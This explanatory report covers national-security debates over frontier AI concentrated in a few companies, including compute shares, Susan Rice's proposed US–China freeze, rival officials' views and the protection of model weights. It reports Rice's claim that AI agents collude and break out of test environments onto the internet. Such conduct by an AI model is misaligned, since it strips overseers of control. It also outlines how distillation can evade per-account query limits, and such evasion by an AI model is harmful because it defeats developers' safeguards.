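# National security arguments about the development of advanced AI by a few companies

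## What is the argument, and which companies is it about?

A handful of private companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and several of these companies say that they are approaching machines more able than any human being. Some people with long careers in security, among them Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Barack Obama, regard this as a danger to national security. Researchers, legislators and a few of the companies' own leaders share the worry, though often for different reasons. In its barest form the argument has three premises:

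1. A few companies will build AI systems of great military and economic weight.
2. Those companies answer to their owners and to markets.
3. States can neither see nor direct enough of what the companies do.

Conclusion: national security is at risk.

A few terms recur in this debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems that exist at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans, or more so, across a wide range of intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a much wider sense.)

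Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, supplied by chips and data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter these open-weight models, including by removing their safeguards.

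### How firm the premises are

The first premise is partly a forecast. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a 2026 discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for simplicity that American companies will have AI able to reason and act on its own across many fields within three to five years. Employees of the companies who were interviewed for the paper did not agree on the date. Economists tend to expect slower effects, because chips, data centres and adoption all take time. But US forces already use AI in their operations, so the premise does not depend entirely on future advances.

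The second premise rests on a contrast with nuclear technology. The US government developed the atomic bomb itself, and companies entered civilian nuclear power only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. AI companies are selling their technology while still discovering what it can do and how it can go wrong. Commercial incentives can still be compatible with security. CNAS expects business and government customers to be fairly averse to risk, which gives developers a reason to make reliable products. That incentive is weaker with consumers, who know less about what they are buying and do not bear all the harm from a failure, and a company that keeps a system for its own use has no outside customer to satisfy.

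That last case also supports the third premise, since outsiders find it hard to examine a system that never goes on sale. CNAS notes that safeguards against misuse are at each firm's discretion, and the paper recommends that governments compel companies to disclose certain severe risks, particularly those from internal use. But governments can influence companies because they buy AI, control chip exports, and can attach security conditions when they approve data centres. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over how much a state must see and direct to have "enough", which is a matter of judgement.

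### The developers and the owners of the chips

"A few companies" refers to both the developers that train frontier models and the firms that own the chips the models run on, two groups that only partly overlap.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

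| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its own data centres |

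All five companies are American, partly because Epoch AI began with the ones it knew best, as *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. The paper says the leading Chinese developers also belong at the frontier in principle, since a developer with less compute can still compete on the quality of its models.

Scores for model quality give a similar picture. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The uncertainty on each score is larger than the differences between the four American models, so their order means little. On these numbers, the four American companies were at or very near the front, with Chinese developers further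 behind.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data do not cover every owner, and they rate each chip by its peak speed, which can differ from its performance on real work. Google held about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only Google and Meta are on both lists, which together name eight companies.

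OpenAI and Anthropic therefore lead the field but own very little of the hardware they depend on. The leading developers together also don't use most of the world's AI compute. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million units, compared with about 16 million in operation worldwide at the time, assuming chips take three months to install. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and the developers' share rises to roughly half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram.

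### Where the "two-thirds" figure comes from

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, has given a starker figure, saying that three companies control two-thirds of cloud computing capacity. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) introduced his remarks at a Washington panel on 8 December 2025 as a warning about AI compute, but quoted him as referring to "all the cloud compute capacity in the United States". In a speech on 14 January 2026, Wheeler (2026) applied the same fraction to the whole world's cloud computing capability. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the adapted text of that speech, names no source for the figure.

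The likely source is a market survey. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, or 63% together after rounding. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the same three shares and describes them as two-thirds of cloud revenues, which is accurate enough. However, these shares measure revenue rather than computing capacity, and they include much ordinary computing unrelated to AI. They also leave out the chips that Google and Meta keep for themselves.

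Wheeler's claim is about right for worldwide cloud revenue, and newer data do not weaken it. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reported 67% for the same three companies, although it may define the market more narrowly. The claim is too strong for AI compute. In an earlier Epoch AI estimate, it took five companies to reach two-thirds, including Meta, which has no public cloud business.

### What the companies plan to spend

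By the end of October, four of the five chip owners had announced a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Oracle, which uses a different financial year, expects to spend $90–95 billion in that year, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026).

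These sums overstate the cost of frontier AI, because most of the money goes into data centres and chips that also serve ordinary cloud customers, search and advertising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That figure is closer to what a single developer needs, but few organisations other than governments and the largest companies could match it.

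### How far behind the open-weight models are

If anyone could download a model as good as the best, control over the frontier would matter much less. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, the researchers took the strongest open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. This standard is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons, which allow for uncertainty in the scores. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

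The true gap may well be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best systems, so the comparison omits them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months, as of October 2026, in cyber capabilities, which matter more for security than an average over many subjects.

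Practitioners, however, see open models catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same programming tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. The May estimate predates both models. Open models are nearly as capable as closed ones but are used much less. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

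### Which of these figures point to lasting concentration

Chip ownership is the best evidence of lasting concentration. The five owners' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years, and the assets last for years. Google told investors, in remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, that its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to forty. The three leaders in the cloud market have also kept a steady combined share, with 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's count.

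The spending plans are weaker evidence, because a plan can change within a quarter. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft has already cut its plan by $5 billion, though the company blamed late deliveries from suppliers and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Widespread spending cuts would slow the build-out but would not obviously reduce the companies' control of the chips they already have.

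The developers' ranking is even less stable. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely, and SpaceXAI agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The combined weight of the leading group may last, however. Epoch AI illustrates this with a calculation. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total, including theirs, triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI assumed these growth rates, and in the same article it doubts that such growth can continue unless the economy is transformed.

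Open-weight models match any particular capability of the leading companies' models within months. Yet the average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the leaders have renewed their advantage as fast as others have eroded it. The speed at which capabilities spread matters more to someone worried about criminals with powerful tools, while the leaders' continuing advantage matters more to someone worried about the power of the companies themselves.

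### Six strands, and a test for all of them

People who call the companies a security risk have several different dangers in mind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misaligned goals in the systems themselves, and effects that emerge from society as a whole, with competition as something that worsens all of them. The national security debate needs a finer division, into six strands:

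- Theft: a foreign state steals model weights or research secrets and gains the capability without having developed it.
- Misuse: a person, group or state uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or to make a biological weapon.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot reliably stop.
- Dependence: a government comes to rely on AI that a supplier, or the supplier's home state, can withdraw.
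- Private power: a company gains so much economic, political or even coercive strength that a state can no longer check it.
- Conflict between states: the race to build advanced AI, or the fear that a rival will win it, makes a confrontation more likely.

The strands overlap, and Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several causes. People can misuse a stolen model, and a race between states can push developers to release systems they do not fully control.

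All six could be real even if neither the small number of companies nor their private ownership is to blame. The three premises describe a situation, but concluding that it endangers the country requires comparing it with another situation. CNAS does not claim in its paper that one market structure is better for security than another. It warns that a near-monopolist may become too big to fail, which erodes the government's power over it, and that a scattered market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI or to agree on safety practices.

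Two questions therefore help to sort the claims: would the risk be smaller with more developers, and would it be smaller with a state as the developer? If the answer to both is no, the risk comes from the technology and not from its concentration. The answers can differ from one risk to another, since a change that reduces dependence on one supplier may give thieves more places to break into. They also depend on details that advocates of more developers or a state project do not always spell out. For example, ten new companies with ten new sets of chips would add to the world's AI capability, whereas dividing the existing chips among more companies might slow progress at the frontier.

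A criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital might ask a chatbot to find a way into the hospital's network. The gang needs only one developer whose safeguards fail, so having fifty developers instead of five gives it more to try and does not help the hospital. State ownership would not help either if the state offered the model to the public, as the companies do now, because the model could find the same flaws and its safeguards could fail in the same way. The state could keep the model to itself, and the gang would then have to look elsewhere, but a private company can do that too. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 because of the security flaws it could find. In both cases the hospital is safer because fewer people can use the model. This risk therefore comes from the technology, not from how many companies develop it or whether they are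 private.

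## What have Susan Rice and other former security officials said?

Susan Rice worked on AI policy in government before campaigning on it. She ran President Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council until May 2023 and helped broker the voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies announced at the White House that July. The companies promised, among other things, to have their systems tested before release and to protect the weights of unreleased models. In 2024 she warned that China would steal American AI secrets. Since then she has talked mostly about dangers that don't depend on theft. This may be only a change of emphasis, since she told The Contrarian, an American political news site, in late September 2026 that she had been worried for many years.

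### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, with Rice among the first signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reproduces the text in the institute's press release, which now has a date in March 2026 although the statement is five months older. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it:

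1. a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and under control, and
2. "strong public buy-in".

That is nearly the whole text. The signatories do not specify who would impose the prohibition, how it would be enforced, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. They also do not mention China or the companies. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not apply to today's products. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, though a company that could not meet the demand would still be barred from developing superintelligence.

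The institute released its own national poll with the statement. In it, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people who want ordinary regulation and people with no opinion. The 64% is a better guide to public support, though the institute was campaigning for that answer.

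Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, also signed, indicating that he supports a prohibition until both conditions hold. The press release lists him as a notable signatory but does not give his reasons, so readers cannot tell from it whether he is worried about weapons, loss of control, the power of the companies or something else.

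Two less prominent former officials did give reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Obama's National Security Council, wrote that nobody should release a technology as capable and as lethal as humanity until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, called superintelligence without safeguards "power without moral restraint". Beall does not oppose competition with China. Testifying to a House committee four months before the statement, Beall (2025) distinguished the familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage through AI from an unprecedented race to superintelligence. Someone who accepts that distinction can want the United States to win the contest and still want nobody to race to superintelligence. Mullen may hold this view too, but he did not say so in the press release.

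### What Rice fears, and whom she distrusts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Rice contributed to a joint piece on AI in the New York Times that month and then explained her position at length to The Contrarian.

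Rice said that misuse of AI is one of her two main worries. Terrorists, hostile states or individuals could use AI to make cyber weapons that disable the electricity grid, the water supply, the internet or the financial system. They could also use it to design a new pathogen that is both deadly and easy to transmit. Rice said these capabilities already exist and that people have demonstrated them.

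The evidence is stronger for cyber weapons than for pathogens. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, reviewed the same dangers in a New York Times article of 4 May 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation republished part of it as *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). Al-Ittihad's fuller Arabic version, *الذكاء الاصطناعي والأمن القومي الأميركي*, names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5 as systems that had found flaws in basic software that had gone unnoticed through decades of use. On biological weapons, Ball and Buchanan write only that terrorists might use AI to help make them.

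Rice also fears that people will lose control of AI, which she regards as the greatest risk. She described AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that collude, break out of the closed environments where companies test them, reach the open internet and do things their creators never intended. She said that events of recent weeks had provided evidence of this.

Rice also said that the country cannot leave its future to a handful of "billionaire tech bros" who created the problem without regard for the consequences. She welcomed their willingness to put more weight on safety but would not rely on it, because their industry has billions of dollars at stake, "if not trillions". Her view of voluntary promises has hardened since 2023, when she helped the White House obtain them from several of the same companies. She does not trust the present government either. Trump had already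 proposed letting the companies regulate themselves, and Rice said she would not take his word or theirs.

Her two fears would still apply if the state owned the industry, since terrorists could also misuse a model that a government released to the public, and an agent could escape from a government laboratory. She distrusts private ownership, but she would hardly trust a state project under Trump either. This may be why her proposals would restrict what developers can build but not who owns the industry.

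Rice wants domestic legislation, prepared jointly by agencies including the Defense Department, the intelligence services, Commerce and the Treasury, in consultation with industry and academic experts. Regulators could update the rules as the technology changed. She concedes that legislating would be hard, since Congress has still not protected children from social media after 20 years, so she would approach China at the same time or even earlier.

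### How the freeze would work

Rice calls her international proposal a "freeze-in-place". As she explained it to The Contrarian, it has four steps:

1. Washington and Beijing each order their own companies to stop training, developing and deploying their most advanced models. Rice means the models that are on the way to superintelligence.
2. Leading technical experts from the United States, China and other countries form a single team. They come from companies, universities and nonprofits, and they look for technical solutions to misuse and loss of control.
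3. Once they have solutions, every later model must include the resulting safeguards. Competition between companies and between countries then resumes.
4. If the experts cannot solve the problems, the freeze becomes permanent, and AI does not advance beyond its present level.

Rice compares it to the Winter Olympics, when the National Hockey League stops its season so that the best players can join their national teams. In her version, the players would all join one human team. During the freeze, governments would also work on legislation and wider international agreements. Rice says this is what responsible and competent leaders would do "in an ideal world", so she is describing a goal rather than predicting that Trump will adopt it.

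The freeze goes further than the prohibition she endorsed in 2025, because it would start now and would stop models well short of superintelligence. But it would be easier to lift in one respect, because it would end when the experts succeeded, whether or not the public agreed.

To halt deployment of the most advanced models, governments would need to define them, perhaps by the amount of computing used to train them, and decide whether the halt covers models already on sale. Rice's fallback, in which AI stays where it is today, suggests that customers could keep what they have. But if dangerous capabilities already exist, as she says, a freeze at today's level would leave them in place while the experts work. Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The freeze would therefore do more about loss of control, a risk that grows as systems become more capable,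 than about misuse of existing systems.

### Could either side check that the other had stopped?

Each government would need to know that the other's companies were obeying. Training a frontier model takes many chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could track the chips and check what they are running. The industry would be much easier to freeze than one with a hundred developers, because Washington would have to watch only a few developers and the handful of companies that own most of the chips.

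Research is harder to police because a small team can look for better training methods on modest hardware. Each improvement reduces the computing power that a dangerous model needs, so a limit that works at the start of a freeze may be too loose a year later. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, says the country should build, among other things, technology for verifying possible agreements. That suggests the present tools are not good enough.

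Rice responds to worries about the race by saying that nobody gets ahead or falls behind during a freeze, which is true only while both sides comply. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months on average. Many of the best of these models are Chinese, so this lag may roughly indicate how far China is behind the United States. If so, a Chinese developer that secretly kept working at its usual pace would reach the frozen American frontier in about four months and then pass it. An American developer that cheated would extend an existing lead. Both governments would have reason to worry, but the Americans could lose their lead to a fairly short breach.

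Even perfect compliance might not preserve the balance, because Rice's freeze covers models but not chips. Both countries could keep building data centres. Ball and Buchanan estimate that the United States produces nearly a hundred times as much computing power as China, so American companies might have a larger advantage when the freeze ended than when it began. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for limits on chips as well, or for an end to American export controls.

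### Would China agree?

Rice argues that cooperation is in China's own interest. She describes China as a repressive society built on absolute control, whose leaders therefore do not want to lose control of AI. They would also gain nothing from terrorists having weapons of mass destruction. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, likewise argues that the United States and China need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. This seems right but incomplete, because a government that fears losing control of AI may still continue developing it if it thinks it will handle the danger better than its rival.

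Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the American executives' statements alarmism, and the state newspaper Global Times described the proposed slowdown as a Cold War manual for AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *China refuză să încetinească dezvoltarea IA și atacă liderii tech americani*. These reactions are weaker evidence against Rice's plan than they may seem, because she would impose the same halt on both countries. Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a request that Washington restrict sales of key technologies to China, and Global Times was objecting to this.

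Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave some support to each side of the argument that same weekend. He wrote that China should speed up its system for preventing AI risks and cooperate broadly with other countries. He also complained that some countries use national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology, as The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports. If the Chinese government shares this view, it might join a freeze but would probably want concessions on chips in return.

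Several Americans with experience of China are doubtful about cooperating with it on AI. Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he supports narrow talks accompanied by maximum pressure, which falls far short of a joint halt. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that an AI channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Rice's team of Chinese and American experts would face that risk because they would work together on the most advanced models.

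Beall favours a deal with China but has encountered distrust there. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

The American government is an obstacle too. Trump answered Amodei by saying that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. The Center for American Progress says important groups may not work on slowing frontier AI development until the American or Chinese government shows that it thinks this is possible. But a government has little reason to show interest in a plan that nobody has worked out in detail. Shortly before Trump and Xi met, the Atlantic Council's *Don't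 count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rely on an agreement or rule one out.

### Who would decide that the problem was solved, and what would waiting cost?

The experts would have to agree on what counts as a solution, which is difficult for both misuse and loss of control. Safeguards against misuse can make an attack harder without making it impossible, so the experts would need to decide how much remaining risk to accept, which is partly a political question. For loss of control, a test on today's models may not show how more capable ones will behave. Team members would also have their own interests. Company employees would benefit from an early restart, and a researcher who expects catastrophe might never be satisfied.

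The Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem because it requires broad scientific consensus, though its second condition at least gives the public a say in how much risk is acceptable. Under Rice's plan, development resumes only after the experts succeed, so a disagreement among them would keep the freeze in place. She openly accepts this. For anyone who thinks the benefits of more advanced AI are large, it is the proposal's biggest drawback.

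Those benefits could include better defences. A model that finds flaws in hospital software helps the people who repair the software as well as those who want to attack it, and a freeze would delay the next such model for everyone. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, described civilian benefits too in a summer 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. He spoke of higher productivity, progress on energy and public health, and access for every person to teachers and personalised medical care. He also said that the United States led at the frontier but was behind in applying the AI it already had to national security. That is a reason to think a pause would do less harm than it sounds, because government agencies and businesses would have plenty to do with existing models if they could keep them during a freeze.

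Delay would also be valuable if governments used the time well. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the pace of AI. Rice accepts the drawbacks of delay because she thinks AI could cause millions of deaths and possibly human extinction. A delay of a year or two will seem worthwhile to readers who give those outcomes even a modest probability, but not to those who think them very unlikely. No calculation can settle the matter while experts disagree so widely about the probability.

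### Officials who would protect the American lead

Sullivan shares some of Rice's fears but has proposed a different policy. In 2022, as national security adviser, he brought government agencies together to plan for an AI arms race with China. They considered possibilities ranging from trade wars to real wars and the arrival of AGI. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* connects this work with his decision to tightly restrict the advanced chips that American companies could sell to China.

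In the summer of 2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within a couple of years was distinctly possible, though not inevitable, and that governments should plan on that basis. He sorted the issues into security, economics, society and existential questions. His security risks included cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups, which Rice also lists, and new weapons that might give a rival state a military advantage. He set aside the existential questions as "too imponderable at the moment". When the interviewer pressed him, he said he took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them, and that work on the nearer problems would prepare governments for the larger ones.

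Sullivan's policy on China was to "compete like hell" and to manage the competition closely enough to keep it from becoming a conflict. He did not expect either side to win outright. He also did not want detailed rules for AI at that stage, since nobody knew where the technology was going. He preferred to have legal tools ready for Congress or the president to use when needed. Sullivan and Rice differ most over uncertainty, which he treats as a reason to stay flexible and she treats as a reason to stop until experts know more. But he gave this interview a year before her proposal, and before the incidents she cites as evidence of lost control.

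Whether a lead in AI lasts matters to both of them. In an article for Foreign Affairs, Sullivan had set out eight scenarios, including one in which a country that falls behind can catch up fairly easily. In February 2026, an interviewer in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) suggested to him that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model surprised many people at the start of 2025, might be evidence for that scenario. Sullivan agreed that the model had advanced China's capabilities, but he said that his staff had followed the company for well over a year before the model appeared. If catching up is easy, a lead protects the United States less than the case for Sullivan's chip controls assumes, and the country loses less by giving up some of that lead for safety.

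Ball and Buchanan, who belong to different parties and served very different presidents, wrote their article in May 2026. They agree with Rice that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacks urgency. They disagree with her about the American lead, which they want to protect. They would tighten export controls on advanced chips, act against smuggling and monitor sales of chip-making equipment more strictly. But they would also cooperate with China on catastrophic risks that threaten everyone, such as terrorists with biological weapons.

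Ball and Buchanan propose independent audits of the companies. Congress would require outside bodies, under government supervision, to check what AI developers claim about safety and what they do. This would address the distrust that Rice expresses, and it does not depend on Beijing. It would not stop a company from building an uncontrollable system unless the auditors also had the power to halt the work. Ball and Buchanan add that the government's own AI safety institute, founded under Biden and prominent in Trump's plans, went a long time without a director and still needs money and experts. In their view, Congress had done even less, having passed no law to manage AI risks or China's access to the technology. Buchanan also advises AI and cybersecurity companies.

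Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state and no relation to Susan Rice, puts winning the AI race first. "We absolutely have to win this race", she said in February 2025, so that a democracy, not an authoritarian state, leads in these technologies. She too sees dangers. In Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, she refers to the "existential nature" of the technologies and says that regulation will come, though she does not want it to stifle innovation. But she expects China to hide problems and do without guardrails, as she says it did over COVID, so she sees the dangers as another reason to move fast. She also views the companies differently, counting an innovative private sector among the country's advantages, alongside federal spending on university research.

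Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, gives another reason to want the lead. He told the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated AI, its models would spread the characteristics of the Chinese Communist Party around the world. These are serious concerns, but a lead addresses only some of them. It reduces the chance that China gains a military advantage or sets the terms on which other countries use AI. It does not reduce the risk that an American system escapes control, and developing AI faster leaves less time to prevent that.

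Some of the most vocal support for the AI race has come from companies that profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and each won several lucrative contracts. Their financial interest does not make the argument wrong, and there is no sign that Condoleezza Rice got it from them. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He later became Meta's chief AI officer, and in 2026 he warned that humanity might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, without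 making either step conditional on China.

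## Can private companies protect what foreign states want to steal?

Susan Rice stressed the danger of theft in 2024. A company's ability to prevent it depends on what the thief wants, because files, ideas and negotiating positions need different kinds of protection.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the most complete thing a foreign state could steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes them as the product of everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the developer chose before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights. After that, nobody can monitor how the thief uses the model.

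Weights are also the easiest of these assets to guard. They fill terabytes, so security staff have a fair chance of noticing a transfer, and most employees can use a model through software that returns answers without exposing the file. Even so, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

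Training methods are harder to protect. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole two years of improvements would need only an eighth of the computing for the same result. This would be especially useful to China, which has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. The thief would still need data, chips and skilled staff to turn the methods into a model.

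A method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods could leak, and the experts they consulted thought that several that involve people, such as careless talk by employees, were highly feasible even for unsophisticated attackers. The main defence is to divide the knowledge, so that few people know a whole method and few computers store one.

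Research plans and knowledge of customers can be valuable too. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, told Fox News Digital that a spy doesn't have to steal a whole model. "You can just find out what they're working on," she said, and who the company's partners and adversaries are. A foreign government could use this information to bargain with a developer or to decide which research to copy. Plans go out of date faster than weights or methods, but many people need to know them. Protecting them depends mostly on office security, such as controlling who can enter a meeting or search internal messages.

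### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The process has three steps:

1. The copier opens accounts with the original developer and sends the model a very large number of questions, for instance programming problems.
2. It saves the answers, including any worked steps that the model shows.
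3. It trains its own model to give similar answers to similar questions.

The copy has different weights but may perform nearly as well as the original on the kinds of task the questions covered. Developers routinely copy their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when an outsider does it without permission.

RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the company sells the answers. A developer can limit the number of questions from each account and block suspicious patterns, but a determined copier can spread the work over many accounts, and tight limits annoy honest customers. The copier learns only what the answers reveal, and it needs chips and a fairly capable model of its own. A company can largely prevent distillation by withholding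 a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it loses sales.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

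| Level | Attacker that the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The world's most capable cyber institutions in their top-priority operations |

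SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, such as keeping weights on servers and off personal laptops. They do not cover insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. At SL3, the company gives fewer people access, makes those who have it use an interface that is hard to copy from, and searches its premises for hidden devices. It also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners.

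At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. If a server holds a two-terabyte model and can send out only a gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to copy it. SL4 is meant to stop attackers who can mount operations at that level more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop a state that puts its best people and tools into a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a proposed standard for that level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

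The levels are based on expert judgement, and RAND found that experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Any error probably makes states look weaker than they are, because many of their operations never become public. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

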